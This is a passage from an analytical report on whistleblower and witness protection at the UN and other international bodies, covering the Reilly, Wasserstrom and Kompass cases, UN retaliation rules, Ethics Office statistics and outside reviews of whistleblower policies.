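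The tribunal did not find that the office had confirmed his name, or that a confirmation had led to the pressure on his family. The authorities may have found out another way. The danger to Chinese activists in general is well documented, though. Cao Shunli died in March 2014 after months of arbitrary detention, according to ISHR's *HRC55*. Journalists have since interviewed 105 people in 23 countries about China's efforts to silence its critics abroad, according to ICIJ's *New UN report highlights China’s alleged targeting of human rights activists*. Neither source connects these cases to names that the UN confirmed.

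W01's own anonymity may be weak. The published judgment gives the years, and in one instance the months, in which the authorities acted against his relative, so officials who took part could probably work out who he is.

### Reilly's complaints

Reilly told her manager about the practice, and then her manager's superior, who advised her to trust the manager's political judgment. She reported it to OIOS, the UN's internal investigator, in 2013 and 2015, and it refused both times to investigate. She also told several senior officials, including the Secretary-General in 2018. The UN did not challenge this evidence at the tribunal.

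In March 2017 the High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote to Reilly that internal bodies had reviewed or investigated all her allegations. Judge Tibulya found evidence that nobody had investigated the practice of giving names to China. In 2019 the UN appointed a panel to look into Reilly's complaints against two senior officials, but it limited the panel to harassment and abuse of authority and told it to leave out the names given to China.

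Confidential information about Reilly's own case also leaked. In 2016 she had asked the UN's Ethics Office to protect her from retaliation. In February 2017 a news site, Inner City Press, published a confidential Ethics Office memo about her allegations, a leak Reilly blamed on the Ethics Office. The next day the human rights office issued a press release denying that a staff member had suffered reprisals. Reilly objected that the press release discussed her confidential complaints in public, but in 2022 the Appeals Tribunal ruled that it had neither defamed her nor breached the confidentiality of any investigation.

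The official who ran the Human Rights Council branch lost some confidentiality too. Reilly's written evidence to the British Parliament, *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People’s Republic of China (PRC)*, quotes from the statement he gave the panel in December 2019. He said that he told visitors the office could not see who had registered. He then added, in what he called a confidential discussion, that "we do have access to all the information we want". If her quotation is fair, it seriously undermines the UN's assurances to other governments. Reilly obtained the statement in 2023 through her court case, which shows that what a witness tells an administrative inquiry in confidence can reach the other side years later.

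### Her dismissal and the judgments

On 10 June 2020 a UN under-secretary-general told Reilly in writing that she was not authorised to discuss these matters with governments or the media. Reilly considered the instruction illegal. Over the next nine months she wrote to EU politicians and to American, Irish, Austrian and Swiss officials, gave at least ten interviews, and posted or shared more than 300 tweets. She accused the UN of complicity in genocide and called on governments to withhold funding.

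In August 2021, as she faced dismissal, campaigners used the Whistleblowing International Network's *Open letter to United Nations Secretary-General Mr António Guterres* (2021) to ask for an independent investigation of her original concerns. The UN dismissed her that November, with pay in place of notice and half of her termination indemnity.

Judge Tibulya upheld the decision in November 2023. UN policy protects staff who report misconduct to outsiders under certain conditions, and the judge found that Reilly's letters to governments and the EU met them. Reilly believed that activists were in danger, the UN had never given her a written answer, and nobody had paid her. But the judge found that her interviews and tweets were serious misconduct, because the policy does not cover a public campaign.

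The judge also found two faults in the disciplinary investigation. One of the investigators had abused a previous investigation to retaliate against a staff member, according to an earlier UN appeals board. The investigators also failed to interview Reilly's witnesses or consider her reasons, though Reilly herself had turned down eight invitations to an interview. The judge decided that neither fault affected the outcome, because the tribunal had considered the missing evidence itself.

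The judge accepted that Reilly saw a significant threat and had evidence for it, but was deciding whether the UN could lawfully remove her, not whether the office had put anyone in danger. Reilly wrote in her evidence to Parliament that she did not appeal this judgment, but she overstated it when she wrote that the judge had confirmed the danger of the policy and the truth of her reports.

She did appeal two related judgments and lost both appeals in 2025. In the first, the UN Appeals Tribunal upheld the UN's decision to close her complaints against the two senior officials. The second concerned retaliation. In July 2020, an ethics official from the UN's refugee agency had reviewed her latest request for protection and found a preliminary case that she had faced constant retaliation since 2013. The UN rejected the review because it covered older complaints and because the reviewer had not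 asked for the UN's side. The tribunal held that the rejection was reasonable, according to the UN's official summary, *2025-UNAT-1559, Emma Reilly* (2025).

The tribunals decide employment disputes, so none of these rulings determines how the confirmations affected the activists. The activists have no equivalent court where they could raise that question.

### Why a confirmation is a disclosure

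An investigator could make the same mistake with people who report in secret. The UN office thought it was being careful when it stopped handing out lists and only answered questions about particular people. But a government that writes its own list and gets a yes or no for each name learns nearly as much.

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer asks OLAF whether she or her colleague has been in touch. If OLAF truthfully says that the colleague has not, it identifies her. It also identifies her if it answers questions about everyone else and declines to comment only on her. To protect her, OLAF would have to refuse every such question, even when the answer is a harmless no.

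A rule against confirming a reporter's name is easy to write, but officials will find it awkward to follow when the question comes from a government whose cooperation they need. An AI inspectorate would face this problem whenever a member state asked which of its engineers had been talking to inspectors. The UN's rule on discretion did not stop staff from confirming names to diplomats, perhaps because they regarded answering diplomats as part of their normal duties. A stricter rule would explicitly exclude confirming a name from those duties.

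## Protection from retaliation at the United Nations

Secrecy no longer helps people whose names have become known, so they need a rule against retaliation by their employer. The UN has had one since December 2005. Emma Reilly spent years seeking protection from retaliation. Two other officials, James Wasserstrom and Anders Kompass, got into trouble while the 2005 rules were in force. António Guterres, the new Secretary-General, replaced those rules in January 2017.

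Guterres set out the new rules in the UN bulletin *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017). A revised version, ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, followed that November, according to the United Nations library catalogue. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) reports that the office still applied the revised version in 2025. The UN was reviewing the rules again that year.

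The procedure below follows the January text, and the UN Ethics Office's more recent descriptions agree with it on the main steps. The January text allowed staff, interns and UN volunteers to use the procedure, and the office's *Protection Against Retaliation* page adds individual contractors and consultants.

### How a request for protection works

Suppose a UN procurement officer tells the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) that her director is steering contracts to a friend. Two months later, the director moves her to a post with almost nothing to do.

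Reporting misconduct counts as "protected activity" if the person reports in good faith, within six years of learning about the misconduct, and gives the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) information that supports a reasonable belief that it occurred. Passing on unsubstantiated rumours does not count. A person who only answers questions in an authorised investigation or audit is also protected.

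A staff member who believes she was moved in retaliation for reporting misconduct has six months from when she learned of the move, or should have learned of it, to ask the Ethics Office for protection. The office then conducts a preliminary review to determine whether she engaged in protected activity and whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence at first sight, that her report contributed to the move. It aims to finish within 30 days of receiving all the information it requested.

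If the Ethics Office finds no prima facie case of retaliation, the complainant has 30 days to seek a second opinion from the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, which consists of the heads of the UN's ethics offices. The alternate chair can refer the case for investigation.

If the Ethics Office finds a prima facie case of retaliation, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) investigates and aims to report within 120 days. In the meantime, the Ethics Office can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the alleged retaliatory action. With the complainant's consent, it can also recommend a temporary transfer or leave on full pay.

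The burden of proof is now on the UN, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway, or that the move was not meant to punish, intimidate or injure her. If the evidence is inconclusive, she should win. The rule needs to be this generous because the UN holds most of the records and her director is unlikely to have written down a bad motive.

But the 2005 rules did not include the UN's second defence. They required the UN to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the director moved her because colleagues no longer trusted her after she reported him, and he meant her no harm, the move would have been retaliation under the 2005 rules but may not be under the new ones.

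### Who can order a remedy

The Ethics Office reviews the findings of the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) and decides whether retaliation took place. If it did, the Ethics Office cannot reinstate a staff member itself, but it recommends a remedy to the head of the staff member's department, who has 30 days to reply in writing. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the office can make a recommendation to the Secretary-General, who also has 30 days to reply.

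| Who | What they do in a retaliation case | Can they order a remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| OIOS | Investigates | No |
| Ethics Office | Decides whether retaliation occurred | No, it only recommends |
| Alternate chair of the Ethics Panel | Reviews a finding that there is no prima facie case | No, but can have the case investigated |
| Head of department | Answers the Ethics Office's recommendation | Yes |
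| Secretary-General | Decides on interim measures and unresolved recommendations | Yes |
| UN Dispute Tribunal | Hears appeals against the administration's decisions | Yes, with limits |

A staff member who reports retaliation can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal if the UN's response to the Ethics Office's recommendation, or its failure to respond, directly affects her terms of employment. She can also challenge the decision she considers retaliatory there, whatever the Ethics Office concludes. That appeal has its own deadlines, and the UN's bulletin on retaliation does not pause them while she waits for the Ethics Office.

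The UN Dispute Tribunal can order only limited remedies. Its statute, as the judge quoted it in *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2013), lets it cancel a decision or award compensation, normally no more than two years' net base pay. If the decision was about an appointment, a promotion or a termination, the tribunal must also set an amount that the UN can pay instead of reversing the decision, so a dismissed whistleblower can win her case and still not get her job back.

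### James Wasserstrom and the Kosovo electricity company

From 2003, Wasserstrom ran a small office in the UN mission that then administered Kosovo. The office coordinated the oversight of publicly owned companies but could not give them orders. In October 2006 he learned that Kosovo's energy minister wanted to take over the board of KEK, the electricity utility. He thought this would let politicians interfere in the company's decisions, and he wrote to his superiors to object. By his account, they gave him no support.

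In 2007 Wasserstrom took his concerns to the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). He also passed on rumours that a bidder for a new power plant and mine would pay a "facilitation fee" of hundreds of millions of euros, some of it to local politicians and senior UN officials. No tribunal decided whether the rumours were true. In *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2012), Judge Goolam Meeran of the UN Dispute Tribunal found that Wasserstrom had acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct, mismanagement or at least flawed decisions.

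That May, the mission told Wasserstrom that his assignment was ending. His office was to close on 30 June. He then signed a contract to work for Kosovo's telecoms company and Pristina's airport, two of the enterprises his office dealt with. He did not first ask whether this created a conflict of interest, so his superiors had a fair reason to look into it.

UN border police stopped him as he drove towards Greece and took his passport. Officers escorted him back to Pristina and searched his car and his home. His office was behind crime-scene tape for months, and posters with his photograph were put up at the mission's headquarters so that guards would keep him out.

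He complained to the Ethics Office on 3 June 2007. In July it found a prima facie case that the mission's actions were out of proportion to his alleged wrongdoing and were linked to his cooperation with OIOS. The UN kept him on full pay while OIOS investigated.

In April 2008 OIOS concluded that the mission had decided to close Wasserstrom's office before he cooperated with investigators, so the closure could not have been retaliation. It described the searches, the posters and the sealing of the office as excessive but found "no evidence" that they were retaliatory. The Ethics Office accepted this and dismissed his complaint. According to Wasserstrom's account in The Jakarta Post (2013), his protection ended that month and his employment ended seven months later. He also said that a criminal investigation in Kosovo had ended without charges and that a UN inquiry had cleared him.

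Judge Meeran found two serious mistakes in how the Ethics Office had handled the case. OIOS had looked for proof of retaliation and found none, but the rules required the UN to prove that it would have treated the whistleblower the same way if he had not made his report. The Ethics Office should have noticed that OIOS had applied the wrong test.

The office's director, Robert Benson, also admitted that he had read the 22-page OIOS report but not the attached witness interviews, which would have given any reader questions for OIOS. In the interviews, Kosovo's chief international judge denied issuing a search warrant, contradicting the mission's legal adviser, and several witnesses thought the treatment unjustified for an administrative matter.

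Judge Meeran upheld Wasserstrom's complaint in June 2012 and ruled on compensation in March 2013. Wasserstrom had asked for up to $3.13 million. Meeran wrote that he found it difficult to imagine a worse case of high-handed treatment and that a retaliatory motive was the inescapable inference, but he awarded only $50,000 for distress and humiliation.

The two figures differ because most of the claim was for lost salary, pension and benefits. Meeran held that these losses came from the end of Wasserstrom's employment with UNDP, which had lent him to the mission and was not a party to the case. The judge also found too little evidence that the mission had closed the office in retaliation. Wasserstrom's largest loss therefore went uncompensated, even though the tribunal agreed that he had been treated appallingly.

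Meeran added $15,000 in legal costs because the UN had persistently refused to obey orders to hand over the full OIOS report. Wasserstrom needed it to show what the Ethics Office had overlooked, so the secrecy that usually protects people who report misconduct made it harder for him to prove his case.

### Why he lost the appeal

UN tribunals can hear challenges only to an "administrative decision", meaning a decision by the administration that directly changes someone's legal position, such as their contract or pay. The UN Appeals Tribunal applied this rule in *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014), after Wasserstrom had challenged the Ethics Office's conclusion that nobody had retaliated against him. Two of the three judges held that this conclusion was not an administrative decision, because the Ethics Office can only make recommendations, and that the Dispute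 Tribunal should therefore never have taken the case.

The judges therefore cancelled the $50,000 without deciding whether anyone had retaliated. They unanimously upheld the $15,000 in costs, which was less than half of the roughly $37,000 that his lawyer had charged or valued for the dispute over the OIOS report alone.

According to the majority, Wasserstrom should have challenged the closure, the end of his contract and the searches directly. He had not requested management evaluation, the internal review required before such a challenge. Wasserstrom argued that his 2008 appeal to an older UN board met this requirement.

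Judge Mary Faherty dissented. In her view, the Ethics Office's conclusion plainly affected the complainant's conditions of employment because it ended his complaint and denied him every remedy in the 2005 rules. She also found nothing in those rules that required him to challenge each action separately before a court could review the office's work.

Faherty was right that, in effect, the majority's reading lets staff get a judge to look at the outcome only if the Ethics Office has already agreed with them. The administration has to respond only if the office finds retaliation, and that response is what the staff member can challenge. The majority's reading does fit the office's formal role, since it can only make recommendations.

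In another judgment, the United Nations' *2014-UNAT-475, Gehr*, the same tribunal held that a preliminary finding of no prima facie case cannot be appealed either.

### Anders Kompass and the report on abused children

Kompass, a Swede, directed field operations at the UN human rights office in Geneva, where Reilly also worked. In July 2014 he received a confidential internal report from the Central African Republic. It contained allegations that soldiers had demanded sex from hungry boys in exchange for food at a camp for displaced people near Bangui airport.

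According to VOA's *UN Sex Abuse Whistleblower Resigns*, 14 French soldiers were accused, and the children were aged eight to 15. The Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group, reports that the allegations also covered troops from Chad and Equatorial Guinea.

The French soldiers were not under UN command, though news reports often call them peacekeepers. France, not the UN, could put them on trial. Kompass said he wanted the abuse to stop and the French authorities to investigate.

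A Swedish whistleblower told the UN Dispute Tribunal that he spoke to a French diplomat on 23 July, informed one of his bosses soon afterwards, and gave the French authorities a report on 7 August, according to The Local's *Swedish whistleblower's suspension lifted by UN* (2015). The UN disputed his account.

In spring 2015, about eight months after he handed over the report, the UN suspended him. Its main complaint was that he had not removed the children's names, as Fox News reported.

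This argument was serious because the boys had accused armed men stationed nearby, and a leak could have exposed them to threats or revenge. Kompass could perhaps have sent a redacted version first and let France request the names through a more secure channel.

But French investigators would have needed the names eventually, because they could hardly investigate an assault without finding the victim. Kompass had also given the report to a government that could prosecute, not to a newspaper. If the UN's real concern was the children's safety, suspending him eight months later did nothing to get the names back.

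In May 2015, about a month into the suspension, the tribunal ordered the UN to lift it, but OIOS continued to investigate him. That December, an independent panel appointed by the Secretary-General to examine the UN's response to the abuse exonerated him and described the UN's handling of the allegations as a "gross institutional failure".

OIOS closed its case in January 2016. After nine months of investigation, it wrote to him that the evidence "does not substantiate the reported misconduct", according to IBTimes UK.

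Kompass resigned anyway later that year. He complained of "complete impunity" for officials who had abused their authority and said that his superiors had expressed no regret for how they had treated him, according to *Top UN whistleblower resigns, citing impunity and lack of accountability*. Fox News reported that a spokesman for the human rights office had confirmed the resignation.

Kompass was back at work within about a month, whereas Wasserstrom fought for seven years and in the end received only part of his legal costs. One reason for the difference is that Kompass challenged the suspension itself, which was plainly a decision by the administration. An AI inspectorate could spare its staff this problem by letting its ethics office freeze a suspension or transfer while the office investigates.

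### How many people ask for protection

Demand has more than doubled since 2021. The figures below come from the UN Ethics Office, which serves about 46,800 people.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Findings of retaliation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

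Most enquiries are requests for advice. Over the five years, the office completed 223 preliminary reviews, found a prima facie case in 39 (17%), and made 14 findings of retaliation. The 39 cases and the 14 findings do not cover the same group of people, because an investigation may end years after the review, but the odds are poor for someone who asks for protection.

Some people who ask the UN Ethics Office for protection are in ordinary disputes with a manager and have never reported misconduct. Others may have suffered real retaliation but have no evidence connecting it to their report. The office's totals combine both groups, so it is hard to tell from them whether more requests should succeed.

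Most requests fail at the preliminary review. Five of the ten investigation reports that the Ethics Office received in 2025 led to a finding of retaliation.

The alternate chairs who review the Ethics Office's refusals rarely overturn them. In 2025 they upheld 17 and overturned two. The office's director, who chairs the panel, reviewed ten decisions by other UN agencies' ethics offices that year and overturned four. These numbers are too small to prove that the alternate chairs are too lenient, but there is reason to suspect it, because they head other ethics offices and are judging the work of a colleague who reviews theirs.

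Investigations are slow as well. The United Nations reports that OIOS received ten new retaliation cases between July 2024 and June 2025 and completed two investigations, one of which led to a recommendation. These figures exclude peace operations, which probably helps explain why the Ethics Office received more than two investigation reports in calendar 2025.

The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) took an average of 11.4 months to complete investigations of all kinds, nearly three times its 120-day target for retaliation cases. It had permission to hire more investigators, but hiring restrictions had left most of the posts empty. Three of the Ethics Office's five findings in 2025 came from cases that began in 2023, so the complainants in those cases waited more than a year.

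The risk of retaliation can last for years after an investigation. In one case OIOS investigated, a staff member who had been a witness in an OIOS investigation several years earlier complained of threats and negative statements to colleagues and outside contacts. Protection that ended when the original case closed would not have helped this witness.

### Whether the new rules would have changed the outcome

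Wasserstrom would probably have done better at the Ethics Office under the 2017 rules. These explicitly require the office to review the documents behind an OIOS report, not just the report, and to find retaliation unless the UN meets its burden of proof. A director who skipped the interviews would now be breaking a written rule, and the conflicting evidence about the search warrant would have made it hard for the UN to meet the "clear and convincing" standard.

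The UN could still have used its new defence, arguing that the police and prosecutors were pursuing a suspected conflict of interest and had no wish to punish him. He would also have found it no easier to challenge the decision to close his office, because it apparently dated from October 2006.

If the Ethics Office had found in his favour, it would presumably have had to send its recommendation first to the head of the mission, one of the officials he had complained about. He could have appealed against a refusal to act on it. The 2017 bulletin is clearer on this point because it expressly allows such an appeal.

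If the Ethics Office had again found no retaliation, nobody would have had a duty to review the decision that ended Wasserstrom's complaint. The bulletin confirms the 2014 judgment by stating that staff cannot appeal against the office's recommendations. The January text lets the alternate chair review only a finding that there is no prima facie case, and Wasserstrom had already passed that stage. He could still have challenged the searches and the end of his contract directly, but only if he had done so in time.

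It is less clear whether the new rules would have protected Kompass. The 2005 rules protected people who reported misconduct by UN staff, and the French soldiers were not UN staff. The 2017 rules also cover reports of wrongdoing by "any person" if it would be manifestly harmful to the UN. Sexual abuse by foreign troops in a country where the UN was working could meet that test, but the UN might have argued that the abuse harmed its interests only indirectly.

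Kompass would then have had to justify reporting outside the organisation. Under the bulletin, an external report must be necessary to prevent a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law, and the person making it must not accept any payment. He could probably have met both conditions.

The bulletin also requires a reason why internal channels would not work. One acceptable reason is that the UN has failed to tell the person in writing, within six months, the status of an earlier internal report. Reilly could rely on that reason, but Kompass handed over the document only about two weeks after speaking to the diplomat. He would instead have had to show that he had grounds to expect retaliation from the people he should have reported to, or that evidence was likely to disappear if he told them.

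This is a lot to expect of someone who believes soldiers are abusing children and may do it again tomorrow. A rule with an exception for immediate danger to life or safety would have suited his case much better.

The 2017 reform allowed the Ethics Office and the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) to act before any retaliation happens. UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (2017) listed this among the major changes. If OIOS thinks that someone who has reported misconduct is at risk, it can alert the Ethics Office with that person's consent. The Ethics Office can then ask senior managers to watch how others treat that person.

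OIOS made no such referrals in 2021 or 2022 and ten in 2025, when it was handling well over a thousand reports. Some people probably refuse to be referred because a manager asked to watch for retaliation against them will guess that they have reported something.

Critics welcomed the reform but wanted more. A statement published by the UNCAC Coalition (2017) that January called enforcement the real test and accused the previous Secretary-General of using every available bureaucratic manoeuvre to avoid protecting whistleblowers. The UN was still considering whether to protect its contractors' employees and whether to change whom the Ethics Office reports to. The office now presents its annual report directly to the General Assembly, but under its 2005 terms of reference the Secretary-General appoints its head.

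The bookkeeper at the road-building company would be little better off if her employer worked for the UN. Under the January text, retaliation against a contractor's employee for reporting misconduct "may lead to disciplinary or other appropriate action", but she could not use the Ethics Office's procedure to ask for her job back.

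## How outside reviewers grade whistleblower protection

The Joint Inspection Unit oversees the UN system from outside the individual organisations. In *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations*, two of its inspectors, Cronin and Afifi (2018), graded 23 written policies against 22 indicators of good practice. The policies included the UN's 2017 rules on retaliation and covered 28 organisations, because five bodies share the UN Secretariat's policy.

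No policy met every indicator. Of the 506 ratings, 295 (58%) were "fully addressed". By a count of the ratings table, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) did best, with 19 of the 22 indicators fully addressed. The UN Secretariat had 14 and the International Labour Organization (ILO) had six.

### How a policy earned credit

The inspectors gave full, partial or no credit for each of 22 indicators: six on channels for reporting misconduct, four on protection against retaliation, three on support for complainants, four on the handling of cases, and five on the clarity of the policy.

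One indicator measures whether staff can report both confidentially and anonymously. Fourteen policies earned full credit, eight earned partial credit and one earned none. UNDP got partial credit because its promise of confidentiality covered only complaints of retaliation. The International Telecommunication Union got no credit because its policy stated that the organization had no obligation to keep a reporter's identity secret once the reporter had revealed it. The World Food Programme earned full credit even though it refused anonymous complaints of harassment or abuse of authority.

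Another indicator measures whether a policy clearly defines whom it covers. All 23 policies earned full credit, including three that covered only staff. Those three would not protect the bookkeeper at the road-building company, but they scored as well as a policy that clearly included her.

The inspectors also treated unwritten practice inconsistently. No policy specified the languages in which people could report, but the inspectors gave nearly every organisation full credit because its staff said they accepted reports in all its working languages. The UN Secretariat's Ethics Office kept a database of retaliation complaints, but the Secretariat got no credit for recording complaints because no written rule required a database.

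Organisations could contest their draft ratings. The inspectors then changed 175 of the 506, raising 155 and lowering 20. Some of the increases probably corrected mistakes, since organisations sent documents the inspectors had not considered. But the review describes no similar step in which people who had used a policy could challenge a rating as too high.

### What staff said

The inspectors also invited all staff by email to take a survey in late 2017, and 15,862 people answered, about 10% of the workforce. Response rates ranged from 2% at UNDP to 44% at the World Meteorological Organization. The survey was available only in English and French, and about 20,000 local employees of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had no work email account.

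Cronin and Afifi report a margin of error below 1%, which assumes a random sample. But respondents chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance may have been keener to do so.

Of the respondents, 45% said they had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, and 47% of those had reported it. An international survey that the inspectors used for comparison found a median reporting rate of 59%.

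The retaliation figure is harder to interpret. According to the review, 12.8% of people who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation suffered retaliation. The comparison survey found rates of 33% in the private sector and 41% in the public sector, so the UN would appear unusually safe.

But the review also states that the 760 respondents who had reported retaliation were 40% of those who suffered it, which makes 1,900 victims. If 1,900 is 12.8% of the people who had reported misconduct or cooperated with an audit or investigation, there were nearly 15,000 such people, almost everyone who answered the survey. Only about 3,400 respondents said they had reported misconduct. Unless nearly all the others had cooperated, the 12.8% is probably a share of all respondents, and the rate among people who reported misconduct could be much higher.

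Witnesses who stayed silent most often said they did not trust the organisation to take meaningful action (66%). Fewer cited fear of retaliation (39%), though 56% doubted the organisation would keep their report confidential and protect them. None of the 22 indicators measures whether an organisation acts on reports that turn out to be true.

### Good rules and bad treatment

The review's own evidence shows how little a written provision can mean in practice.

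| Provision | Policies that had it | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| A formal channel for complaints of retaliation | 23 of 23 | Only 26% of survey respondents who reported retaliation went to an ethics office, and 29% were satisfied with how ethics offices handled their reports |
| Protection such as a transfer | 22 of 23 in full | Organisations recorded 34 instances of protection for 278 complaints made from 2012 to 2016 |
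| A time limit for the preliminary review | 22 of 23 | Organisations met their time limits in only one of the individual cases studied |
| A duty on the organisation to prove it would have acted the same way without the report | 17 of 23 | Most investigating offices said they treated retaliation like any other misconduct |

The second row looks worse than it is, because only 62 of the 278 complaints passed the preliminary review and the UN's refugee agency could not supply figures on protection. The last row is more worrying, because investigators had made the same mistake in James Wasserstrom's case and some interviewees said their organisations had copied the rule from someone else's policy. The burden of proof was not one of the 22 indicators, so a policy's rule on it did not affect its score.

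All 23 policies also earned full credit for describing how senior managers would help to protect a reporter, but involving these managers offers no protection when they are the threat. In one case the inspectors studied, the head of an organisation threatened not to renew a staff member's contract unless they dropped a damaging case. In another, someone pressed a staff member to reveal confidential sources so that the head could deal with the allegations directly.

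Both stories come from interviews with 17 people who had reported misconduct or retaliation. They volunteered, many through ethics offices, so they may not be typical. The inspectors could not check the interviewees' accounts with the organisations without risking their confidentiality. Treatment is much harder to grade than policies mainly because the evidence about what happened to a particular person is usually secret, one-sided or both, whereas anyone can check a policy's rating against the published rule.

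WIPO's top-scoring policy was only three months old when the review period ended in December 2017, while the case figures covered 2012 to 2016. The high score therefore does not measure how WIPO had treated the people who filed the six retaliation complaints it received in those years.

### Do better policies go with more reporting?

Cronin and Afifi do not appear to have compared each organisation's score with its staff's answers, although the survey asked people where they worked. But they did publish survey results by organisation size. The table shows these beside the average scores, counting the five bodies that share the Secretariat's policy separately.

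| Size of organisation | Average number of indicators fully met, out of 22 | Witnesses who reported misconduct | People who reported the retaliation they suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 14.4 | 50% | 42% |
| Medium | 13.0 | 39% | 35% |
| Small | 12.1 | 41% | 36% |

Large organisations had the best policies and the most reporting. Medium-sized organisations had better policies than small ones but slightly less reporting. Large organisations also have more money, specialist staff and attention from journalists, any of which could encourage people to report. Three groups are too few to separate these causes.

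The inspectors came closest to showing that a rule affects outcomes when they argued for outside appeals. Staff who complain of retaliation need someone independent to turn to if an ethics office finds no prima facie case, and many organisations offered nobody. Complainants from such organisations won 14 of the 21 retaliation-related cases that the ILO's tribunal decided between 2012 and 2016. At the UN Dispute Tribunal, where most cases came from the Secretariat, complainants won eight of 17. The recommendation is sensible, but these figures are weak support for it because the two tribunals may judge cases differently and a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

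The inspectors also noted that the UN's Ethics Panel had overturned 40% of the decisions it reviewed on appeal. That was two of five decisions, too few to show that ethics offices often get cases wrong.

There is no good evidence here that a higher score leads to more reporting or less retaliation, but the grades are still useful for finding gaps. An organisation with no channel for complaints about its own head needs to create one, even if nobody can measure the effect.

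### What happened to the recommendations

The review made 11 recommendations, with deadlines at the end of 2019 or in 2020. In two of them, the inspectors asked governing bodies to create a route for allegations against the head of an organisation and to secure the independence of ethics and oversight offices. The other nine were for the heads of organisations and included outside appeals, anonymous channels open to suppliers and beneficiaries, and training for all managers. The inspectors also wanted each organisation to assess the risk of retaliation before it happened and to publish an annual account of its cases and their outcomes.

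Some organisations made changes before the review came out. UNDP, UNICEF, the World Food Programme and UNOPS (the UN's project-services office) revised their policies in 2018. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been the only organisation without an ethics function, set one up. The recommendations cannot have caused these changes, but the prospect of a published grade may have encouraged them.

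The organisations sent joint comments in December 2018, and the Joint Inspection Unit (2019) replied the following month. It is unclear how many of the recommendations the organisations had carried out by the deadlines. At least one problem persisted at the UN itself, where OIOS's investigations were still slow in 2025, although the inspectors had stressed that retaliation cases need speed.

### Money as pressure

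The Joint Inspection Unit can embarrass an organisation but cannot fine it. To create a stronger incentive, the US Congress passed a law withholding 15% of the US contribution to an international organisation unless the Secretary of State reported that the organisation had adopted best practices on whistleblower protection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017).

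The think tank complained that the United States had used this pressure only once by April 2017. An organisation had little reason to change if it expected the Secretary of State to sign anyway.

Cronin and Afifi nevertheless cited the 2014 version of the condition as a financial reason to create outside appeals. That version was part of an annual spending act, so it would normally lapse unless Congress renewed it. Neither account is recent enough to show whether it still applies.

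Unlike a bad grade, withholding money can hurt the people an organisation serves. A government could also use weak whistleblower rules as an excuse to make a funding cut it already wanted, or overlook them at an organisation it likes. If the Secretary of State looks only at whether an organisation has adopted the right rules, the condition has the same weakness as the inspectors' grades.

### Top marks at the Global Fund

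Two outside assessors spent five months, including 12 days on site, examining the investigations unit of the Global Fund's Inspector General. In April 2025 they concluded that its investigation process had reached "Level 5", the highest level of maturity.

The assessors acknowledged that no internationally accepted maturity model exists for investigations. They adapted a five-level scale that Carnegie Mellon University had developed for software engineering. They also drew on material from commercial firms about investigating misconduct inside a company, although most of the Fund's cases involve outsiders.

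The reviewers read seven investigation reports but judged only their presentation, such as structure and clarity, not whether the conclusions were right. Their list of interviewees includes Board members, managers, staff and consultants, but nobody identified as having reported misconduct to the Fund.

The same assessment contains much less favorable evidence about protection. Three people used an online tool to rate the Fund's whistleblowing system. On "Protection & Remedy", the Inspector General and a manager in the office each arrived at 23%, and the Fund's ombudsperson at 15%. The median among the tool's users was 42%.

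The sample was only three people. The ombudsperson answered "don't know" 85 times, and the assessors suspected that the tool had caused some odd results. They described the scores as qualitative insights rather than a formal evaluation. Even so, the head of the office is well placed to know how it protects people, and a score of 23% should have prompted more questions.

The assessors also reported concerns about psychological safety and fear of retaliation within the investigations unit itself, and asked the office to address them. The Global Fund promised to run awareness campaigns about its whistleblowing policies by the end of 2025. These campaigns can teach people the rules, but they will do little for investigators who already know the rules and do not trust them.

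The two results are consistent, because a process can be efficient and well documented while the people who use it remain afraid. But a donor who reads only that the process reached the top level could easily assume that it also protects whistleblowers well.

### Measuring what happened to people

A better test would be to track what happens to people who report misconduct. A UN organisation could check how many of the people who reported misconduct in a given year still worked there three years later, and how many had been promoted. It could compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who had not reported misconduct. Oversight offices received 10,413 reports of misconduct between 2012 and 2016, so the larger organisations should have enough cases for a useful comparison.

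The danger is that somebody would have to match reporters' names with personnel records. The office that received the reports could do this itself and publish only the totals, and an outside reviewer could check them on site. The totals would need careful reading, since some people report misconduct when they are already in trouble with a manager. The totals would also leave out anonymous reporters and outsiders, such as a bookkeeper whose employer keeps its own personnel records.

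## Witness intimidation and the ICC's Kenya cases

Witnesses for the ICC Prosecutor can risk their lives, while staff who report misconduct at a UN agency mostly risk their careers. The danger to witnesses is greater if the accused run the country where they live. In the Kenya cases, the Prosecutor charged six prominent people over the violence that followed the 2007 election, but the Court convicted none of them. Two of the six, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, became president and deputy president before their trials were due to start.

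### How the Court protects witnesses

Prosecutors decide whom to approach and how. The Victims and Witnesses Section then arranges protection for people whose testimony puts them at risk, according to Polity's *Protecting witnesses, protecting the ICC* (2017). The Section belongs to the Registry, the Court's administration, so the staff who assess a witness's safety are separate from the prosecutors who need the testimony. Judges decide what information to withhold from the public and, for a time, from the defence.

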